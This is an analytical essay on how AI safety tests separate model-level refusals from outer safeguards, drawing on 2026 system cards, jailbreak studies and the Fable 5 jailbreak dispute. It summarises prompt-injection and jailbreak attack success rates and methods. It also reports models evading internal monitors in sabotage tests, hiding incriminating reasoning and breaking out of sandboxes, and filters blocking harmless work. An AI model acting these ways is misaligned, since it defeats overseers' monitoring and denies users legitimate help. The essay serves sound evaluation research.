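Developers of closed models can switch a real product's safeguards on and off around the same model, which most outside researchers can't do. Some publish the results in system cards, the documents that report a new model's tests at release. Anthropic's cards for its Claude models separate the layers in the most detail. Their tests with and without safeguards mostly concern indirect prompt injection, so they are better evidence about an office assistant reading a stranger's email than about a user who wants forbidden help.

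### Claude Opus 4.6 in five tests

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports several injection tests of the model alone. The coding and graphical-interface tests used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. In the graphical-interface tests, the agent operated a computer through its screen, as a person would. The tool-use test draws on the Gray Swan competition described earlier. All figures below are for the model with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning before answering.

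| Test | Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, original attacker | 200 | 0% |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.1% |
| Tool use | 100 | 21.7% |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 200 | 78.6% |

A single robustness score for Opus 4.6 would have to average these figures, and the average would not describe any of the products that use the model. A company buying a coding agent would need a different number from one buying an agent to operate its old accounting software.

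The two graphical-interface rows show that the setting isn't the only cause of the spread. The same model in the same kind of setting went from 0% to 78.6% with a stronger attacker, which Anthropic had requested from Gray Swan because the old one no longer succeeded against Claude models with extended thinking. The perfect coding score may also reflect the attacker's limits. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Shade had broken a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 38 of 40 coding scenarios without extended thinking. Opus 4.8 may have been less robust than Opus 4.6, but an improved attacker seems more likely.

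Against the stronger attacker, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them. The safeguards therefore cut the success rate by almost half for a single attempt, but by only about a quarter for 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in practice, because this attacker was optimised against Claude and the agent could always find the planted text.

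Opus 4.6 refused 149 of 150 forbidden coding requests from malicious users in one test, but only 83.2% in another, which gave it the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic then added Claude Code's system prompt and a reminder, attached to every file the model opened, to consider whether the file was malicious. Refusals rose to 99.6%, and the share of legitimate tasks that succeeded rose from 91.8% to 95.6%.

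Anthropic ran that second test on three older models as well. Their refusal rates ranged from 63.1% to 77.8% without the additions and from 95.1% to 97.4% with them. The four models ranked in the same order with and without the additions, but the additions shrank the gap between best and worst from 20 percentage points to 4.5. Both additions are text that the model reads, like the notices in Han's experiments, so these results don't show what a separate filter would do.

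### The same browser safeguards around different models

The best evidence on separate filters comes from Anthropic's browser tests. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic published attack success rates for four models under three conditions. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Safeguards from the Opus 4.5 launch |
|---|---|---|---|
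| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With the earlier safeguards, the model's score was a good estimate of the system's, off by less than half a point for Opus 4.5. The newer safeguards cut every rate by at least 80% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst systems from 3.5 points to one. A refusal score indicates the level of the system's score only while the outer safeguards have little effect.

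Opus 4.5 ranked first throughout, but Haiku fell from second without safeguards to last with either set. The earlier safeguards reduced successful attacks by 22% on Sonnet 4 but only about 7% on Haiku. This looks like the reversal the theory section described. The evidence isn't firm, because the half-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 under the newer safeguards could be chance, and the models did not all face the same attacks.

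The Opus 4.6 card has a larger version of the experiment, with 389 scenarios and ten attempts at each. The table covers models without extended thinking and converts Anthropic's percentages into the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the Opus 4.5 launch | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 192 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63 | 4 | 6 |
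| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

Here the models rank in the same order in every column. Changing from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would protect 181 more scenarios without safeguards, but only five more with either set of safeguards. The updated safeguards prevented a smaller share of the more robust models' failures. They protected 96% of the scenarios in which Sonnet 4.5 failed without safeguards, 90% for Opus 4.5 and 73% for Opus 4.6, though the last figure is based on only 11 scenarios. Kariyappa and colleagues found a similar pattern.

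The updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through than the old ones on all three models. Anthropic switched because the new ones are faster and produce a fifteenth as many false positives in real traffic. It points out that Opus 4.6 with the new safeguards does better than Opus 4.5 with the old ones, failing in three scenarios instead of four. Opus 4.6 with the old safeguards failed in only one. Anthropic seems to have given up most of the model's improvement in exchange for fewer false positives. That may well be a sensible trade, but someone who saw only the model's score without safeguards, which improved from 63 failures to 11, would have expected a much safer product.

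### Gray Swan's injection benchmark

By July 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5, Claude models scored too well on the older tool-use benchmark for it to be useful in comparing them, so Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built the new benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. People competed in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, to plant instructions that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across many models.

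A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0%. Anthropic ran Claude models in this test without additional safeguards, so these scores are for the model alone. The 1,130 attacks were also static, since nobody revised them for Opus 5.

Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, had a rate of 16.5% at 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 20.0%. These comparisons are uneven because Anthropic tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include filters that the Claude models were tested without. Any such filters would have helped the rivals, so Opus 5's lead over the models without filters could be larger than these figures show. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, may have been at a disadvantage because it was one of the models the contestants had attacked, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's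 result isn't directly comparable.

The benchmark also changes between editions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% for Astra at 15 attempts, on 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, so Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Sol comes from the model itself.

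Even among Claude models, the benchmark does not predict the ranking in other settings. The table shows four models, all with extended thinking and without safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding, each attempt | Graphical interface, each attempt | Browser, each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
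| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the four models on the benchmark but the strongest in coding and in the browser. Mythos 5 is close to Opus 5 in three columns and about eight times worse in the fourth. All four models refused between 89% and 92% of malicious requests in a test of Claude Code, so nobody could have predicted these differences from that test. Anthropic ran it with the product's system prompt but no further safeguards.

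### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

Anthropic repeated the last three tests with safeguards on. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, it added filters, which it calls probes, that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, it used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The figures below show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack.

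| Model | Coding (of 40): alone, with probes | Graphical interface (of 14): alone, with probes | Browser (of 129): alone, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13, 4 | 1, 1 | 11, 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8, 11 | 4, 3 | 71, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23, 15 | 7, 8 | 81, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |

In the browser tests, attacks on Mythos 5 alone succeeded about 32 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 alone, but no attack succeeded against either model with auto mode on. Hardening Mythos 5 against these attacks would therefore have been redundant for a user of auto mode.

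In the graphical interface, by contrast, the probes produced no net reduction in the number of scenarios where the attacker succeeded. They cut the success rate of individual attempts by between 28% and 54%, depending on the model, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and usually needed only one. The clearest example is Opus 5, for which attacks succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios. About one attempt in 13 succeeded there, and the probes roughly halved that rate without bringing it near zero. The model's average rate of 0.54% understates the success rate in that scenario and overstates it in the other 13, where every attempt failed.

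Several differences between the tests could explain why auto mode did so much better. It has an extra layer that checks outgoing actions, and the browser attackers had ten attempts instead of 200. The browser attacks came from professional testers, and Anthropic doesn't show that the testers revised them against auto mode. The coding attacker had trained on earlier models, so it was only partly adapted to Opus 5. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios.

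Both layers of auto mode could miss the same attack, because a planted instruction that looks like ordinary office business could get past the probes and lead to an action that also looks ordinary. Anthropic writes that the layers fail independently because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions, but independence doesn't follow from that difference. The browser test can't show whether the layers fail independently, because Anthropic reports results only for the two combined.

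The table also omits a configuration that many people use, in which the probes are on and auto mode is off. Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the browser test, always has the probes on, so this is the configuration users get if they don't choose auto mode. Anthropic left it out to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. If the probes helped as little in the browser as they did in the graphical interface, a Cowork user without auto mode would still be much safer with Sonnet 5 than with Mythos 5.

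### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic also sells one model as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed in September and November. Fable is available to everyone and has filters meant to stop dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive filters, and only vetted organisations can use it. In each version, the two products have the same parameters and therefore the same trained refusals. Any difference in their security comes from the safeguards around the model, so no test of the model alone could detect it.

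Few published results compare Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under attack. The Opus 5 card comes close with a test of requests to interfere with elections. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 298 of 300 harmful requests and Mythos 5 to all 300. In longer conversations, Fable responded appropriately 88% of the time and Mythos 93%, with margins of error of five or six points. Fable's extra filters brought no measurable benefit on these requests, because they are designed to cover biology and cybersecurity. A buyer who knew only that Fable was the more heavily guarded product might have expected it to do better.

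Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 shows that a model's own resistance can improve in one respect while declining in another. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt partly offset this decline.

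Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and accepted that the filter would block some harmless work. A successful jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage, so its filter may need to be stricter even if the model's refusal score hasn't changed. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filter still triggers more readily than the one on Opus 5.

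According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Instead of refusing a request, these filters can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 card reports that adding the filter and its fallback made the combination slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 behaves better than Opus 4.8 on most of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic still thinks the combination is safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm. According to paddo, every successful break in the 5.1 card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. If that is right, the refusal score relevant to all of those failures was the older model's, not that of the model customers thought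 they were using.

Anthropic can also change the outer layers without changing the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it did this in July, when it redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the jailbreak that led to the product's withdrawal.

Version 5.2 keeps the arrangement, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous version's. The count of blocked requests can't confirm that the safeguards are as strong. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests,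 100 of them attacks. A filter that blocked 450 might still catch all 100 attacks and wrongly block 350 legitimate requests instead of 900, or it might catch only 45 attacks. Telling these cases apart requires running the same attacks through both filters.

### OpenAI's return to the model layer

OpenAI strengthened the outer layers before the model itself. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, for GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and improved their coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated attackers had found. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI put more effort into training the model to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

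OpenAI did the extra work mainly because Astra had become much better at hacking. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions that no user wanted. On the second danger, OpenAI argues that monitors cannot replace good behaviour by the model as capabilities grow, and it hopes future models will never trigger the monitors. Its case for more refusal training against jailbreaks is less explicit, and it presents that training mostly as a further layer on top of the classifiers it had already improved.

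The rise from 59% to 91.5% means that the model's failures fell by almost four-fifths. But *Path to Astra* gives no matching figure for the whole stack, and OpenAI states in the system card that its jailbreak tests leave out the production safeguards and measure only one layer. Suppose GPT-5.6's classifiers missed 5% of these prompts and OpenAI kept the same classifiers for Astra. Under the limits in the theory section, the residual attack success could then be anywhere from zero to 5% for each model, so the finished product could have improved by as much as five percentage points or not at all.

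The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over Sol. In the card's static jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says the earlier models' low scores are therefore expected. If the cybersecurity figures come from similar prompts, part of the gap between Sol and Astra exists because the prompts were written to defeat models like Sol. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. It also ran a separate test in which attackers could respond to the model's answers, and they too did worse against Astra than against earlier models.

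The injection results suggest how much the choice of attacker matters. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. In Gray Swan's test, they fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of this difference may come from how the tests count failures, because Gray Swan's figures allow 15 attempts. But OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI trains Astra with the same approach, so the model is likely to do best against that kind of attacker.

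Astra's refusals now depend partly on safeguards outside the model. It refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. The same model can therefore have two refusal rates, and whether dangerous users face the higher one depends on how well OpenAI identifies them. A benchmark run from an ordinary account would measure only the lower rate.

One table in the Astra card compares models with and without a safeguard, although it involves no jailbreaks. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often they caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. The safeguard was a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

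| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Better training made the policy nearly redundant. The policy prevented almost 11 unintended outcomes per 100 tasks on Sol but fewer than one on Astra, and Astra's rate of data leaks was slightly higher with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). With the policy in place, choosing Astra over Sol cut the rate by five points, so hardening the model improved the whole system in this case. But the policy is only text, and an approval step enforced by software might have helped Astra more.

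A model with better refusals can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Greater general capability is a more plausible cause of this control than refusal training. But a developer could overestimate the system's security if it counts a new model's better refusals and assumes its monitors work as well as before.

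### What the developers have reason to show

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the products they are testing, and they decide which settings to test, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish. They can benefit from either a low or a high attack success rate without safeguards, because a low rate makes the model look good and a high rate makes the safeguards look good. Anthropic benefits in both ways from its browser test, which compares the model without safeguards to the model with the strongest safeguards and leaves out the intermediate setting.

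Both companies have also retired injection tests on which their models scored nearly perfectly. This is reasonable because such tests no longer separate good models from better ones, but it makes results harder to compare over time. A reader can't follow one score on the tool-use benchmark from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, or combine results from the two editions of Gray Swan's newer benchmark.

The companies publish some unfavorable results. Anthropic reported the 78.6% for Opus 4.6. It also reported that extended thinking made the model easier to attack on the tool-use benchmark, raising the success rate from 14.8% to 21.7% at 100 attempts. Anthropic didn't have access to the test scenarios and couldn't explain the increase. OpenAI reported that its monitors had become easier to evade. These disclosures make it less likely that the companies hide bad results, but they can't show how a test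 would have turned out with a different attacker.

False positive rates are a more serious omission. Anthropic reports zero in 129 scenarios for auto mode but no false positive rate. In the Opus 4.6 card, it gives the rate for the updated browser safeguards only as a ratio to the rate for the old ones.

For earlier models, Anthropic also reported live bug bounties, in which outsiders attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out, so the model's coding and benchmark scores both come from tests with attackers who had practised on other models.

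## Tests and incidents in products already in use

Products in use provide the most direct evidence about whole systems because developers can't choose who attacks them, whereas they choose both the attackers and the settings in their own tests. But this evidence is a poor guide to how often those systems fail. Criminals have no reason to report successful attacks, researchers seldom publish failed ones, and companies may fix vulnerabilities without telling anyone. The product may also change before anyone repeats a test. Outsiders rarely know which layer failed, because a harmful answer looks the same whether a filter missed it or there was no filter.

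Developers can miss failures in their own records. In 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts of its model tests for cybersecurity incidents but missed a set of runs in which the model had internet access. It came across them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A company looking for incidents in customer conversations would have much less to search if it deleted them after a month.

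### Seventeen consumer products

In 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. The study tested 17 chatbots and writing tools through the web pages their customers use. The researchers chose the products from a list of the 50 most popular generative AI sites and left each on its default model. For each of eight goals, they tried six known strategies that use a single message and two that use a longer conversation. Each strategy had five prompts, each repeated five times, so every product faced 200 attempts per goal. The researchers judged the answers by hand, and the results describe the products as of November 2024.

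All 17 products failed in some way, most of them against several strategies. The table gives average attack success rates for the whole systems.

| Goal | Single message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 28.3% | 54.6% |
| Help with crime | 20.7% | 39.5% |
| System prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Personal data | 0% | 0% |

Rates for the other three goals (self-harm, hateful content and weapons) fell between those for malware and crime. The products were therefore much better at preventing leakage than at refusing harmful requests, and a single score covering both would not accurately describe performance on either.

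Some failures were also more concentrated than the averages show. The 0.4% success rate for training data represents about ten successes, all from one strategy on one product. Only 25 attempts used that strategy on that product, so it worked about 40% of the time there.

Longer conversations look more dangerous in the table partly because Unit 42 picked the two conversation strategies that seemed most effective, while its six single-message strategies included some that hardly work any more. The best single-message strategy produced malware in 73.9% of attempts, more than either conversation strategy did.

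Unit 42 expected the products to have strong safeguards beyond those built into their models, but it concluded that all the products were still vulnerable. It didn't attack the same models outside the products, so the test doesn't show how much the added safeguards helped. It also kept the products anonymous, so readers can't compare a product's result with its model's published refusal score. The study is good evidence that popular products in 2024 were easy to jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether products with more robust models were safer.

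### Fable 5's first three days

The public record is more detailed for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has stricter filters. At launch, Anthropic reported that participants in an outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside tester asked Fable 5 for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. It complied with none of the requests, whether or not the tester used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

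Fable 5 also made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Because nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests, the results show that the filters detect openly dangerous work, but not whether they can withstand an attacker.

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that the filters against the most dangerous uses work separately from the model. The company also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s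 Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), by contrast, stated that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days.

If Anthropic's account is right, Pliny got past the model's refusals but not the filters. The new filters that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The attack on the system would therefore have failed if the aim was help with a sophisticated cyberattack, but it may have succeeded if the aim was advice on manipulating people. On subjects the new filters don't cover, the system depends more on the model's refusals, so a refusal score should be more informative about the system's security there.

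Outsiders could not settle the dispute from screenshots. Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the filters to obtain dangerous content, but only Anthropic could do that review.

### The withdrawal and the return

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both products for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing a product, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

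Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

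Anthropic describes the jailbreak's output as routine defensive work. But its first statement mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities, not exploit code, and its published list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block. The best argument that the jailbreak did little harm is therefore that other models could already do the same thing.

The Amazon case would have been hard to predict from a refusal benchmark. According to Anthropic, the request resembled defenders' everyday work, so a model that refused it would also have to refuse many legitimate users. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument about phishing emails. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new filter for this technique, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

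The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted its controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks.

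The withdrawal is weak evidence that Fable 5 was less secure than its rivals. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fable 5 drew unusual attention because its underlying model was so good at hacking. A less capable product with weaker safeguards might never have made the news, so the number of reported jailbreaks depends partly on how closely people looked.

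### The enlarged safety margin

Anthropic sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5's filters redirected a request to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, harm begins at 80, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 20 points. A filter that blocks scores of 75 or more would then let through harmful requests with true scores from 80 to just under 95. Blocking from 50 would let through only requests with true scores below 70, none of which is harmful.

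In the second case, requests with scores from 50 to 69 still get past a filter that was supposed to block them. A tester who counted each of these as a successful jailbreak would report a vulnerable product, even though the attacker obtained nothing dangerous. Widening the margin makes the filter block more requests, which can increase the number of jailbreaks testers find while reducing the harm those jailbreaks do.

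The margin offers little protection against a jailbreak that makes a very dangerous request look completely ordinary. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks and said at the end of June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

### An automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

The largest outside test of Fable 5 is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In June, Franco used an automated attacker to pursue 7,826 harmful goals against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three other models judged the apparent successes, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if at least two rated it harmful. Franco confirmed 702 jailbreaks of Fable 5 and 1,620 of Opus 4.8.

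Static attacks, which disguised a request in a fixed way, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Almost all the successes came from attacks that reworded the request persuasively or revised it after a refusal. The most effective attack was TAP, which Xin and colleagues also used. The table gives TAP's success rates on some of the study's subjects.

| Subject | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.4% |
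| Crime and economic harm | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Child safety | 27.6% | 13.7% |
| Ethical and social harm | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| All subjects tested | 11.5% | 6.1% |

It is hard to tell whether these scores measure a model or a system. Franco reached both models through a third-party gateway to their public API, and warns that the study doesn't model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. But some of Anthropic's filters probably ran anyway. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the API blocks flagged requests unless a developer turns on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

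Two of Franco's results fit that explanation. First, Fable 5's relative lead over Opus 4.8 is by far the largest in cybersecurity, which Fable 5's new filters cover. TAP attacks in that category succeeded about 28 times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5. The lead disappears for harmful advice. Second, in a later revision of Franco's study, Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91.0% of the attempts in the two attack families run in full on all the models, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Blocked requests could account for many of the empty replies, though refusals by the model or faults in the gateway could also produce them. The cybersecurity result also suggests that the fallback was off, because with it on, Opus 4.8 would have answered some of the blocked requests harmfully.

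The cause of the empty replies matters for prediction. Among attempts that got an answer, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. If filters caused most of the empty replies, the two models may be about equally robust, with the filters making Fable 5 the safer product. The comparison is imperfect because the two models did not answer the same prompts, and the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most openly harmful. Mythos 5 would have made a better comparison, since it is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer filters, but Franco did not test it.

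Franco's revision also shows how much the count depends on the judges. It used five newer judge models and required four to agree, which cut the confirmed jailbreaks to 620 for Fable 5 and 1,315 for Opus 4.8. On the attacks run in full against both models, Fable 5 had the lower jailbreak rate regardless of how many judges had to agree.

The revision adds Fable 5.1, which did worse than both older models. Across the same two kinds of attack, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The success rate of persuasive rewording, which needs only one message, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The size of the increase is uncertain because the Fable 5.1 tests used a newer model as the attacker. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 4.8 when only one or two judges had to agree. The direction of the change is consistent with the decline that Anthropic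 found in Mythos 5.1's answers to single harmful requests.

Fable 5.1 was worse than Fable 5 in some areas but better on child safety, where TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A company that upgraded could therefore become safer or less safe depending on its users, and it couldn't have predicted which by testing Fable 5.

### Why counting jailbreaks doesn't measure harm

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The suspension cut the testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum. The fall is probably a real improvement, but the counts don't show how much danger remained.

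Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
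| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

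If each level were five times as serious as the last, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. If all 130 jailbreaks of Opus 4.7 were at CJS-1, and Fable 5 had ten at CJS-1 and one at CJS-4, Fable 5 would be slightly worse off, at 135 against 130. These severities are invented, but they show why a drop from 130 jailbreaks to 11 can't establish that a product has become safer.

The scale also measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, but today it would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce the same results as the Amazon jailbreak, that jailbreak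 would seem to belong at CJS-0, even though it took two products off the market for more than two weeks.

This way of measuring harm has its own weaknesses. Anthropic has an interest in how severe jailbreaks of its products appear, and it drafted the scale just after a dispute with the government over one of them. The baseline also rises whenever any company releases a more capable model, so a jailbreak's severity rating can fall even if it remains just as useful to a criminal.

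The severity scale also covers only cybersecurity. Franco confirmed 702 jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June, of which five concerned cybersecurity and 106 concerned child safety, so the scale would leave out 697 of them. A count would include them all but treat them as equal. A risk assessor needs to know what each answer contained and what somebody could do with it.

### When a leaked system prompt matters

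Pliny also published what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt. Unit 42 and most of the leakage benchmarks described earlier would have counted this as a successful attack. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent such leaks. It publishes its system prompts, so an attacker who extracts one learns nothing that isn't already on the company's website. Training the model to refuse these requests more reliably would improve its leakage score without making Anthropic's product more secure.

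Secrecy matters more if the prompt contains something users shouldn't have, such as a password, a customer's details or an unannounced price. It can also matter if the prompt describes internal tools that an attacker could then try to misuse. A company can keep passwords out of the prompt, as Serpa and colleagues advise, but some business rules have to stay because the model needs them. To keep those rules secret, the company depends on refusals and an output filter.

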